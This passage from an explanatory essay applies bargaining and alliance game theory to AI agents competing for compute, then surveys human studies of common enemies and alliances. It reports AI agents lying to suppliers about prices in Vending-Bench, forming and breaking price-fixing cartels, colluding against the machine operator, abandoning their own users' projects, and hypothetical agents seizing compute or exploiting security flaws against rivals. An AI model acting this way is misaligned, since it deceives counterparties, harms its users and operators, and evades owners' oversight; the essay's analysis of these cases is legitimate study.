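The simplest solution is to find another ten hours, for example by renting a chip. If the agents can pause without loss, they can take turns instead. A runs today while B waits in storage, and B runs tomorrow, though B has to trust A to restart it.

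They could also draw lots. Suppose they are evenly matched and a fight would destroy 45 hours. The winner would have 55 left, which is enough for A but not for B. B would not survive even if it won the fight, so a lottery raises its chance of surviving from zero to 50 percent. A's chance is 50 percent either way. But if A lost the draw, it could still improve its chances by attacking. The agents would therefore need to give up control of the machine before the draw, for instance to a scheduler that allocates the hours to the winner automatically.

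### Why rational agents may still fight

The political scientist James Fearon examined the same puzzle for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Since war is wasteful, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He considered three reasons why rational leaders might not reach one. The first is that the prize can't be divided, as in the subsistence example. Fearon thought this less important for states because one side can usually compensate the other with something else, but compensation is no use to an agent that has shut down. The other two are that each side knows things the other doesn't, and that the sides can't commit to keeping their promises.

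Private information can cause a fight. Suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. A strong A would get 70 of the 100 hours by fighting, and a weak A would get 30. B would get 10 in either case. B can make only one offer. If it offers A 70 hours, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If it offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and leaves B with 10. If B thinks the probability that A is weak is above one third, the low offer gives it more hours on average. B then makes that offer and ends up in a fight whenever A is strong, although both would have preferred a 75–25 split.

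A strong A can't avoid this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same. Current AI agents do bluff about their fallbacks. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. Its current supplier had refused that price, but the new one matched it.

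Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. The lab counted a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed it had made up the number on purpose. The lies worked on simulated suppliers, but if agents often negotiated like this, suppliers would have reason to ignore such claims. An honest buyer with a low offer from another supplier would then find it harder to get a good price.

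An agent could try to prove its strength instead, by sharing records or letting the other agent inspect its machines, but this can remove the advantage it is trying to prove. Suppose A could win a fight because it has found a security flaw that lets it lock B out. If A shows B the flaw, B can fix it.

### Promises that a stronger partner will break

Even agents that know everything about each other may fight if a deal would change which of them is stronger later. Compute is especially likely to cause this problem, because an agent can use it to build tools, start more copies of itself or search for flaws in the other's defences.

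Suppose agents A and B share a machine that yields 100 GPU-hours a day for two days. A fight today would destroy 20 hours on each day, and a fight tomorrow would destroy 20 of tomorrow's hours. The winner takes what is left. They are evenly matched today, so each can expect 80 hours from fighting now, half of the 160 left. B needs 40 hours today to keep running, but those 40 hours are also enough for B to finish a tool that would guarantee it victory tomorrow.

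Once B has the tool, its fallback is 80 hours and A's is 0. Under Nash's rule, each gets half of the 20 hours saved by not fighting, so B ends up with 90 hours and A with 10. Since A can take at most 60 hours today without shutting B down, A can get at most 70 hours in total by keeping the peace.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Fight today | 80 | 80 |
| Peace, with B taking only 40 hours today | 70 | 130 |
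| Equal split on both days | 100 | 100 |

A therefore attacks today. An equal split on both days would be better for both agents, and B would promise it. But A can't rely on that promise, because B will be able to demand 90 hours tomorrow and will have no reason to hold back. This is called the commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither agent is hostile or mistaken.

B can compensate A for a moderate loss of power, but a large loss may require more hours than B can spare today. If the tool gave B only a 70 percent chance of winning, for example, A's fallback tomorrow would be 24 hours and its share of a deal would be 34. By taking 60 hours today, A could get 94 in total, which is more than it would get by fighting.

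Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a remedy modelled on nuclear disarmament. The two sides take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has taken its step before taking its own. Each continues because stopping would make the other stop too. This works only if no step leaves a side so exposed that the other gains by attacking. Some games have no safe sequence of steps, and working out whether a game has one is computationally hard in general. In the two-day example, B would have to give up its ability to build the tool, and A would have to be able to check this.

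### Reading each other's code

An AI agent is software, so another agent could in principle read it and see whether it will keep a promise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other before acting. The simplest program that cooperates, applied to the earlier game in which two agents hold spare memory, is:

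```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    release the memory
otherwise:
    hold it
```

If both players submit this program, each releases its memory and gets 3 units of work. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program holds its memory, so the player who switched can get at most 1 unit. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even though the game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

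The program is fragile, since an extra comment in one copy makes both sides hold. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that agents with different jobs may need different code anyway. Other versions respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. Some cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate too. Another cooperates outright 1 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. That choice is then copied back up the chain of simulations, so both programs cooperate.

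On average, this takes about a hundred levels of simulation. That is trivial for a short program, but if the program is a large language model, the agents could use more compute on the check than they are bargaining over. Raising the 1 percent to 10 percent would reduce the average to ten levels but make the program easier to exploit.

An agent reading another's code must verify that the code it sees is the code controlling the memory, that nothing else can override it, and what it will do. The last is very hard with neural networks, because a network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and no known method can find a promise in them or prove how the network will act in every situation. Two agents can easily check that they have the same file of numbers by comparing short fingerprints computed from it. But the same network can behave quite differently with a different prompt, and its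 output usually involves some randomness.

An agent could instead run a copy of the other to see what it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a game in which one player can give another $10. The gift is tripled to $30, and the second player can return some of it. Normally the second player has no reason to return anything, so the first gives nothing. But if the first can simulate the second beforehand, the second has to consider that it may be in the simulation, where keeping everything would lead the first to give nothing in the real game. It then has a selfish reason to return a good part of the money. This fails if the second player can tell the simulation from the real game, since it can then return money only in the simulation.

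It may be more practical for two agents to each write a few lines of ordinary code that control the memory, and to check only that code instead of each other's networks. They would still need to be sure that neither agent can bypass the code, for example with an administrator password. Agents may also fail to find such arrangements on their own. In experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, standard learning methods led to mutual defection even when the players could submit programs.

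### Cooperating because the other agent is similar

Two copies of a model might not need to inspect each other. If A knows that B runs on the same model and has the same instructions, A might reason that B will probably make the same decision. This makes releasing look better in the game with spare memory, because each gets 3 if both release and 1 if both hold.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would give it reason to expect the best outcome, and deciding to release gives it reason to expect that a copy will release too. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the action matter. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A should hold, as in the standard analysis.

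The evidential argument can also work for agents that are similar but not identical. Suppose A assumes that B makes the same choice as A with probability *p* and otherwise holds. Releasing is then worth 3*p* to A, and holding is worth 1 because B holds either way, so A should release if *p* is above one third. If A instead assumes that B otherwise does the opposite of A, the threshold doubles to two thirds.

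Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason like this. They told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 percent, then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, repeating each test ten times. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated when similarity was higher than that.

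The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. In all conditions, they often mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. As the similarity score rose, they more often treated the other player's choice as tied to their own. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

For the argument to work, the agents need to verify that they will make similar choices in this situation. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Agents competing for compute usually have different instructions, which may be why they are competing. A high score for general similarity may not be enough either, since two agents could agree on a thousand test questions and still differ on whether to betray each other.

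The models were poor at judging whether a score was relevant. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised such scores as meaningless. Even these two cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. An agent could exploit this by presenting its rival with a fake score and then defecting.

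Similarity scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to a set of questions, then told the models the result. With moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72 percent of the gain that full cooperation would have brought. They achieved less than 2 percent when the questions came from a difficult exam of expert knowledge, on which their answers differed widely. But when the models read one another's answers and explanations for the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, they achieved 62 percent. They seem to have been too easily convinced by reasoning that sounded like their own.

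Similarity also doesn't guarantee that the shared choice is good. The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma were similar enough to settle on the same strategy, but that strategy was to defect at the same time. Two copies that follow causal decision theory will both hold, even though each predicts the other correctly.

### Building a joint successor

A more speculative proposal is for two AIs to build a new one together that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals, then hand over their resources to it and shut down. In the two-day example, this would solve the commitment problem because B would no longer exist tomorrow to demand 90 hours. The successor would have no reason to renegotiate if its goal were to divide the machine equally between A's work and B's.

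The AIs would bargain over how much weight each goal gets. Nash's rule could set the weights, but fixed weights may not be best if the AIs expect different futures. Suppose A is 80 percent sure that demand for its kind of work will rise, and B is 80 percent sure that it won't. A successor that splits 100 hours of compute equally gives each of them 50. If it gives all 100 to whichever of them turns out to be right, each expects 80 by its own estimate. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, showed in 2017 that an arrangement that is efficient by both parties' own beliefs generally gives more weight over time to the party whose predictions come true. The party that was wrong will regret the deal, which is another reason why nobody can be allowed to cancel it.

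The AIs would have to verify that the successor has the agreed goals, that neither AI has given it a hidden preference, and that both have handed over everything, including backup copies. If the successor is a neural network, current methods can't do the first two checks. Developers shape a network's goals through training and can't specify them exactly. A network may also behave as agreed in every test but differently when it meets a particular trigger. If A is better at training networks than B, B also has to trust A's work. An AI that doesn't know how to make a network reliably pursue the goals it wants has good reason not to risk its existence on a successor.

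The proposal also requires AIs that care about what happens after they stop running, because an agent whose only goal is to keep running would not agree to it.

### Outside enforcement

People who don't trust each other usually rely on someone else to enforce their contracts. In the two-day example, B gains 40 hours by breaking its promise, because it gets 90 tomorrow instead of 50. If an enforcer can take more than 40 hours from B for breaking the promise, B will keep it, so A no longer needs to attack and the enforcer never has to impose the penalty.

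Evidence from language models suggests that contracts work fairly well. Kundu and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of other ways to get models to cooperate. In that study, contracts did best, followed by mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them. Reputation and repeated play ranked lower. The similarity scores based on moral and personality questions would rank second, just above mediation, and one variant matched contracts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

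How much an enforcer has to verify depends on what the agreement covers. If it limits only the number of hours each agent uses, the enforcer can meter those hours without understanding the agents' networks. If B has promised not to build a certain tool with its 40 hours, the enforcer has to distinguish that work from everything else B does, which is much harder when B's work is training or running a network. The enforcer must also remain stronger than B as B grows more powerful.

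The owner of the machines is the obvious enforcer in ordinary disputes over compute. But agents can't ask an owner to enforce an agreement that the owner would forbid. They would have to rely on other means, as companies do when they fix prices illegally and can't take a cheating partner to court.

### Agreements that current agents make and break

Price agreements are a useful test of whether agents keep a bargain, because each agent can gain by breaking the agreement and undercutting the others. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts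 this as collusion too, but competing shops also match prices, so matching suggests collusion only if prices stay well above cost. A public list does make collusion easier to sustain, because everyone sees a price cut immediately and can respond to it.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies agreements to keep bids low in Kelly's market, where an agent's share of a resource is its share of the total bids. Two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half of the resource and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9.

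Agents running on Gemini Pro played the equilibrium when their prompt told them to maximise profit in the current round. When the prompt gave them ten rounds and explained that low bids help everyone, they cut their bids and came close to the best joint result. Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity. This test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the prompt also instructed the agents to signal their intentions with a low bid, match a rival that bid low and punish one that didn't. In a similar game, where the prompt asked only for the highest total profit over many rounds, the agents changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

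The low bids were also fragile. In the model Yao and colleagues fitted to the agents' behaviour, an agent became less willing to cooperate as the last round approached, and almost entirely unwilling when the other agent broke the pattern. Larger groups didn't reach the best joint result if they could see only the total of all bids, which makes it impossible to tell who has cheated. The agents gained only by paying the seller less. If the seller operates the machines and uses the payments to fund capacity, the low bids are collusion at the operator's expense.

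In Andon Labs' arena version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location, which often leads to price wars. Nobody tells the agents to make agreements with each other, but some do. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. In the five games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Only Claude Fable 5 proposed collusion, and it went ahead after writing in its reasoning that this was "technically collusion".

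Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but it often broke its agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. These counts don't show which model was the least reliable, because they don't account for how many truces each model made.

Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. It also made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone ($9,235 against $11,182), but refusing to collude can't explain this, since there were no rivals to collude with. GPT-6 Sol didn't collude either, and won three of its four arena games. Such large changes between versions suggest that training influences collusion at least as much as the game's incentives, which hardly changed.

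Agents do sometimes keep an agreement that works against their goals, even without any threat of punishment. In Anthropic's experiment with three incompatible programming tasks, the agents that lost the tournament gave up their own users' projects, although nothing forced them to. Those agents were copies of one model, and they had an unusable server to escape from. The agents in the vending arena came from different developers, and each was trying to make as much money as possible. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear whether AIs from rival developers would honour a bargain over compute that both of them needed.

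## How a common enemy changes the incentive to cooperate

A threat from outside can make rivals cooperate when they would otherwise do better by exploiting each other. Sociologists, political scientists, psychologists, biologists and economists have all studied versions of this common-enemy effect. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, reviews their work and counts nature as a possible enemy, along with individuals and groups, so a flood that threatens two villages qualifies as well as an army does. The review divides the game theory on the subject into four strands:

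- A threat can make each player's own effort more critical to the outcome, so holding back costs more.
- Competition with another group can change how people behave towards their own group, which researchers study in experiments.
- Players can form a coalition against another player in a contest.
- Two players can become friends because they have the same enemy.

Cooperation can benefit even players who care only about themselves when their effort is critical or when they form coalitions. Changes in behaviour during group competition may instead depend on loyalty or a desire to win, which not every player has.

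### Storms and attackers

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, explain the effect without appealing to loyalty. Imagine two neighbouring countries behind one sea wall. The land is worth 1.5 to each, and each can reinforce its own stretch of the wall at a cost of 1. A storm then strikes one of the two stretches at random. If the storm hits a reinforced stretch, the wall holds. Otherwise the sea floods both countries and they lose all their land (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

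| Storm | B reinforces | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A reinforces** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| **A does nothing** | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

Here the two countries' efforts add up. Each reinforced stretch saves the land half of the time, which is worth 0.75 to each country whatever the other does. But the country that reinforces it gives up 1, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma in which neither reinforces, although both would be better off if both did.

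Now replace the storm with an enemy that inspects the wall and strikes its weakest point. A single weak stretch is enough to flood both countries, so a country that reinforces alone wastes its money:

| Enemy | B reinforces | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A reinforces** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **A does nothing** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is now a stag hunt. If A thinks B will reinforce with probability *p*, reinforcing is worth 1.5*p* − 1 to A, so A should do it only if *p* is above two thirds.

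For any given pair of choices, the countries do no better against the enemy than against the storm, and sometimes do worse. They can still end up better off overall with the enemy, because it punishes free-riding by always striking the country that holds back, while the storm hits that country only by chance.

The enemy makes cooperation possible but not certain, since neither country gains by reinforcing alone. Cooperation is even harder in larger groups. Suppose a player in a group of five thinks each of the others will defend with the same probability, independently of the rest. The player will defend only if that probability is above 90 percent, because all four others must defend too. In a group of ten, it has to be about 96 percent.

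The enemy would do better if it couldn't see the defences, because the countries would then be back in the prisoner's dilemma. But an attacker that can see a weak point can't credibly promise to ignore it. De Jaegher and Hoyer suggest that the attacker could hire an agent and pay only for random attacks. They apply the idea to price cartels, in which one careless firm can expose the rest. If the competition authority targets careless firms, every firm has reason to be careful. But if it pays its staff to audit at random, each firm has reason to skip precautions, and the cartel may collapse.

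Fear of an enemy can also help people cooperate against a natural threat. Suppose the countries can't tell whether a storm or an enemy is coming. With the payoffs above, both reinforcing remains an equilibrium as long as they put the chance of an enemy above one third. A well-meaning government that knows the threat is natural therefore has a reason not to tell its citizens. De Jaegher and Hoyer offer this as a rational basis for an old claim in political science, that governments look for foreign enemies to unite their own people.

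### When danger discourages cooperation

Biologists have a similar hypothesis that harsh conditions make cooperation serve each animal's own interest. De Jaegher and Hoyer describe a version that Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin proposed in 1992. Suppose an animal loses 1 by joining a defence if its neighbour also joins, and loses 3 if its neighbour stays out. If harsher conditions raise the payoff from joining by 2 in both cases, the animal gains 1 by joining a neighbour and loses 1 by acting alone, so the game is a stag hunt. If they raise it by 4, the animal gains by joining whatever its neighbour does, so both join.

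On this account, enough danger makes cooperation certain. But the sea wall shows that danger can also have the opposite effect. Suppose that reinforcing a stretch costs only 0.5. Against a random storm, each country then reinforces whatever the other does, because its own stretch is worth 0.75 to it. Against an enemy, a country that reinforces alone still gets nothing for its money, so both may leave the wall weak. A worse storm that strikes both stretches at once creates the same problem:

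| | Storm strikes one stretch | Enemy strikes the weakest stretch, or storm strikes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcing costs 1** | Neither reinforces | Both or neither |
| **Reinforcing costs 0.5** | Both reinforce | Both or neither |

The greater threat can only help cooperation when reinforcing takes a lot of resources, and can only undermine it when reinforcing takes few. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of neighbours who would each install a cheap fire alarm against accidental fires. A single alarm is useless against an arsonist who always picks an unprotected house, so perhaps nobody installs one.

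*By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) finds the same pattern in an evolutionary model where greater adversity means more attacks. If each defender's effort is of little use without the other's, as with the wall, adversity encourages cooperation when cooperating requires a large sacrifice and discourages it when the sacrifice is small. If the efforts depend less on each other, adversity encourages cooperation. But when the attacker also evolves and sets the number of attacks, the common-enemy effect appears in the model only where the efforts depend on each other least.

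An enemy can even stop one country from reinforcing when the other does not. Suppose reinforcing costs 1 again, but a second line of defence saves half the land if only one stretch fails. If both stretches are weak, the countries still lose everything. Against a random storm, one country reinforces because this saves land worth 1.125 to it on average, and the other benefits without reinforcing. An enemy would always strike the other stretch, so reinforcing alone would save land worth only 0.75, less than the cost. Neither country then reinforces, and both lose all their land. De Jaegher and Hoyer's own example is a missile shield that partly protects a neighbouring country. If shields are expensive, one country might build one against meteorites, but neither would build one against an enemy.

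Joint defence is also sometimes wasteful. Suppose two householders each own goods worth 1.5, an alarm costs 1, and a burglar plans to rob one of them. Without alarms, each has an even chance of being robbed and expects to keep 0.75. But an alarm on one house sends the burglar to the other, so a householder who expects the neighbour to install one has to do the same. Both then keep their goods, but each has only 0.5 left after paying for an alarm. Unlike the sea wall, an alarm protects only its owner's goods.

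*Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) studies an enemy that attacks the links between players or the players themselves. A small example shows how attacks on links can lead players to form a network or prevent them from forming one. Five players each gain 1 point for every other player they can reach, directly or through others, and lose 1.5 points for each link they have. Without an enemy, no network lasts. In a chain, the link to a player at the end brings that player's neighbour only 1 point, so the neighbour does better to drop it. In a ring, any player can drop one link and still reach everyone.

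Suppose an enemy will now cut one link. A ring survives any single cut, so each member still reaches four people at a cost of 3, for a net payoff of 1. A member who dropped a link would turn the ring into a chain, which the enemy could cut near the middle. That member would then reach at most two people at a cost of 1.5, for a net payoff of at most 0.5. Nobody gains by dropping a link, so the ring lasts.

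If links cost only 0.5, unconnected people would form them if there were no enemy. But an enemy would cut the first link anyone formed, so a group with no links might never form any. More generally, Hoyer and De Jaegher find that a common enemy can sustain an efficient network when linking costs are high, but can cause a network to disintegrate when they are low.

### Why allies may fight half-heartedly

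Allies all benefit from defeating the enemy, but each would prefer to leave the fighting to the others. *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* (Konrad, 2011) surveys this free-rider problem and the hold-up problem, in which allies that expect to fight each other over the winnings gain less from victory and so have less reason to pursue it.

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, calculate both effects for a contest over a prize of 450. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on the fight. The table compares their results with a contest in which all three players fight for themselves, and assumes that A and B contribute equally when they are allies:

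| | A and B spend in total | C spends | C wins | A and B each expect | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 200 | 100 | 33% | 50 | 50 |
| A and B ally and will split the prize | 50 | 100 | 67% | 50 | 200 |
| A and B ally and will fight over the prize | 18 | 72 | 80% | 13.5 | 288 |

If A and B agree to split the prize, each gets only 225 from winning and benefits as much from the other's spending as from its own. Each therefore spends a quarter of what it would have spent separately. The alliance leaves them no better off and quadruples their enemy's expected payoff. If A and B could act as one player with a single budget, they would spend 112.5 in total, have an even chance of winning, and each expect a payoff of about 56.

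The alliance does A and B more harm than good if they would then fight each other over the prize. Each would spend 112.5 in that fight, so winning the first contest would be worth only 112.5 to each of them, and they hardly try to win it.

Alliances are nevertheless common in war, lobbying and research, which is why Konrad calls their formation a puzzle. The model above may leave out important benefits. *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* shows that alliances can be worthwhile despite both problems if the players' budgets are intermediate in size. Allies' efforts may also reinforce each other, as with the sea wall, or allies may have information to share. De Jaegher and Hoyer also describe a case, worked out by Kovenock and Roberson in 2012, in which A and B each fight C separately on several battlefields. If A is richer than B, A can sometimes benefit by giving B some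 of its resources, even though B keeps whatever it wins, because a stronger B can force C to move some of its forces away from A.

### How hard real allies try

Ke and colleagues tested their predictions on students in Munich. In each of 12 rounds, two allies and a single opponent secretly chose how much to spend on a contest for 450 points, and the computer then drew the winner. The players couldn't communicate, and the computer regrouped them after every round. In one version, victorious allies split the prize equally. In another, they had to fight over it. Each version had 72 participants. The table shows average spending in the last six rounds, calculated from Ke and colleagues' estimates:

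| | Allies together, predicted | Allies together, actual | Opponent, predicted | Opponent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 148 | 100 | 137 |
| Fight over the prize | 18 | 134 | 72 | 165 |

The allies spent far more than a selfish player would, and expecting an internal fight made no significant difference to their effort. This may not reflect solidarity, because people often overspend in such contests even when they fight alone. One common explanation is that they enjoy winning. But if everyone enjoyed it equally and otherwise played as the model predicts, the two allies would still spend less in total than their opponent, because each would get only half the prize. In the version where they split the prize equally, they spent slightly more in total than their opponent. The allies may therefore have felt some loyalty, or may not have considered their partner's contribution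 when choosing their own.

Some allies still tried to free-ride. In a questionnaire afterwards, 31 percent of those who had split the prize admitted trying to spend less than their partner so they could benefit from the partner's effort, compared with 48 percent of those who had to fight over it.

In a later experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), hold-up did have an effect. Allies were more likely to fight each other afterwards if peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts, and expecting this fight made them less successful against the enemy.

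Players who choose to join an alliance may also differ from those an experimenter assigns to one. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let participants choose. Those with little motivation to fight had reason to join and rely on a more motivated partner, while strongly motivated players had reason to stay out. But allies seemed to try harder if they had formed the alliance themselves. Konrad and Morath (2018) point out that a strong player may pretend to be weak so that its ally expects less from it or its enemy relaxes.

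### Separate offers

An enemy can break up an alliance by making a separate offer to one of its members. When the two countries defend their sea wall together, each ends up with 0.5. If the enemy offers A slightly more than this to leave its stretch weak, A does better by accepting. B's reinforcement is then useless, so B may as well stop too, without being paid. The enemy has then destroyed land worth 3 to the two countries for a bribe of just over 0.5.

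The enemy does not need to make A its best possible offer, because A will accept less if it doubts B. Suppose A thinks that B will accept a secret offer with probability *q*. If A refuses its own offer and keeps defending, it can expect 1.5 × (1 − *q*) − 1, or 0.5 − 1.5*q*.

| A's estimate of the chance that B gives in | Smallest bribe that tempts A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.20 |
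| 30% | 0.05 |
| More than 33% | None needed |

Once A thinks the chance that B will defect is above one third, A stops defending even without a bribe. The enemy could therefore try spreading a rumour that it is talking to B, which may work even if B is loyal and doesn't require the enemy to give anything up.

The threat that makes this kind of alliance possible also makes it easy to break, because the enemy needs to bribe only one member, and the bribe required does not grow with the size of the group. In an alliance of ten countries behind one wall, the enemy could destroy land worth 15 with a bribe of just over 0.5. An alliance in which efforts add up is harder to hold together but less vulnerable to bribery, because losing one member leaves the others' efforts as useful as before.

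The allies can try to outbid the enemy. B gains 0.5 from the alliance, so it could give A up to that much to stay, and the enemy would then have to offer A more than 1. In the group of ten, the other nine could offer up to 4.5 together. However, they would have to know about the enemy's offer, and the enemy can make this harder by keeping its offers secret. Each of the nine would also prefer the others to contribute, so the free-rider problem returns.

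The enemy and A also have reason to distrust each other. If the enemy pays A in advance, A can take the money and reinforce the wall anyway. If A leaves the wall weak first, the enemy has no further reason to pay. Nor can A rely on an offer to spare it in return for abandoning B, since A will be easier to attack without its ally. The same commitment problem therefore protects the alliance, unless the enemy has a reputation to maintain or will need A's help later.

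### The enemy of my enemy

Psychologists have a different explanation of why two people with the same enemy become friends. In 1946, Fritz Heider argued that people are uncomfortable when their likes and dislikes conflict. If A dislikes both B and C, and B hurts C, then A dislikes B but welcomes what B did. A can resolve the conflict by starting to like B.

This theory doesn't determine who will side with whom. If A, B and C all dislike one another, any two of them could unite against the third as a common enemy. Which pair forms may depend on who offends first or who seems most dangerous.

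According to De Jaegher's review, game theorists have modelled the same principle through social relations, players who care about one another's payoffs, and indirect reciprocity, in which how a player treats one person affects how others treat it. Suppose that A values each unit C loses as much as half a unit of its own. If B can use 1 unit of resources to make C lose 3, A can give B that unit and get 1.5 units of value in return, even if A doesn't care what happens to B. In a repeated game, A might also help B as a reward for punishing C if C has cheated A. Neither motive gives A a reason to help B with anything unrelated to C.

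### Group feeling and calculated interest

People who cooperate against a rival group may be responding to incentives, to their feelings about the group, or both. Experimenters can separate these motives by checking whether the rivalry changes what people earn.

De Jaegher and Hoyer describe experiments in which groups played games where both cooperation and its failure were equilibria. Some groups competed with a rival, and members of the group that did better earned more. People in these competing groups were more likely to reach the cooperative equilibrium than people in groups without rivals. Self-interest could explain this, because competition may make each player expect the others to cooperate. It is harder for self-interest to explain a 1994 experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, in which people were twice as likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that involved competition between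 groups as in an equivalent one that did not, even though defection paid better in both.

Stringhi, Gil-Gallen and Albertazzi removed the financial reward for winning in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2025), since published as *Unity through rivalry* (2026). In their experiment, held in Nice in 2020, 94 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 32 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the other with 12. After every round, the same pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another. When a game ended, the players got new partners and started again.

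For 48 of the participants, each pair also competed against another pair to earn the most points in total. Winning brought no money, and the players knew this. The rival pair couldn't affect their earnings in any way. The table shows how often participants cooperated:

| | Without a rival pair | With a rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| First round of each game, whole session | 38.7% | 54.9% |
| First round, first quarter of the session | 47.0% | 51.6% |
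| First round, last quarter of the session | 35.7% | 57.4% |
| All rounds, whole session | 31.4% | 36.2% |
| All rounds, last quarter of the session | 29.3% | 39.1% |

The 2025 version's reported increase of 16 percentage points is for first rounds. Over all rounds, the difference was less than 5 points and not statistically significant, although it was larger and significant in the last quarter. The rivalry seems to have prevented a decline in cooperation more than it raised cooperation. People became less willing to start by cooperating as the session went on when there was no rival pair, but their willingness showed no clear trend when there was one.

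Stringhi and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used late in the session. With a rival pair, 23 percent always defected, compared with 38 percent without one. The share who cooperated until their partner defected, and then never cooperated again, was 19 percent with a rival pair and 6 percent without. This second strategy also sustained the exchange of memory and processor time described earlier. With these payoffs, it can sustain cooperation between selfish players if the chance of another round is at least 72 percent, and here it was 75 percent. But cooperation was risky for anyone unsure about their partner.

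A slight pleasure in winning could have been enough to make people cooperate. Stringhi and colleagues' model treats this pleasure as an extra payoff for members of the winning pair. If cooperating raises a pair's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, a player would have to value winning at only 20 points, or 10 euro cents, for cooperation to become the safer choice with an unpredictable partner. The experiment can't show whether people enjoyed winning, felt loyal to their partner, or took the word "team" as a hint that the partner would cooperate.

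Other studies suggest that comparison with another group can increase cooperation on its own, and that a reward for winning increases it further. Stringhi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Böhm and Rockenbach in which people contributed substantially more to their group when they could see how another group was doing. In two other studies they cite, cooperation was higher when the winners received a material reward.

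These experiments mostly involve rivalry rather than danger. A pair that loses an unpaid tournament is no worse off, and its rivals cannot attack it or offer one of its members a better deal. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if cooperation were risky and the enemy could retaliate.

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. Phys.org's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018) reports that a study of manufacturing industries in the United States and Germany found more trust among workers in more competitive industries. Competition may not have made the workers more loyal, however. One of the researchers suggests that employers who can't get their staff to cooperate are likely to lose out to those who can. If so, the less cooperative firms may have disappeared.

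A similar process could explain why people have group feelings. De Jaegher and Hoyer cite Boyd and Richerson's 1990 argument that altruism that could not evolve in a single group may evolve when several groups compete. People may then be inclined to cooperate against a rival even when it can't hurt them and they gain nothing by winning. A player without this inclination would ally against a common enemy only while the payoffs made it worthwhile.

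## Whether an alliance survives its victory

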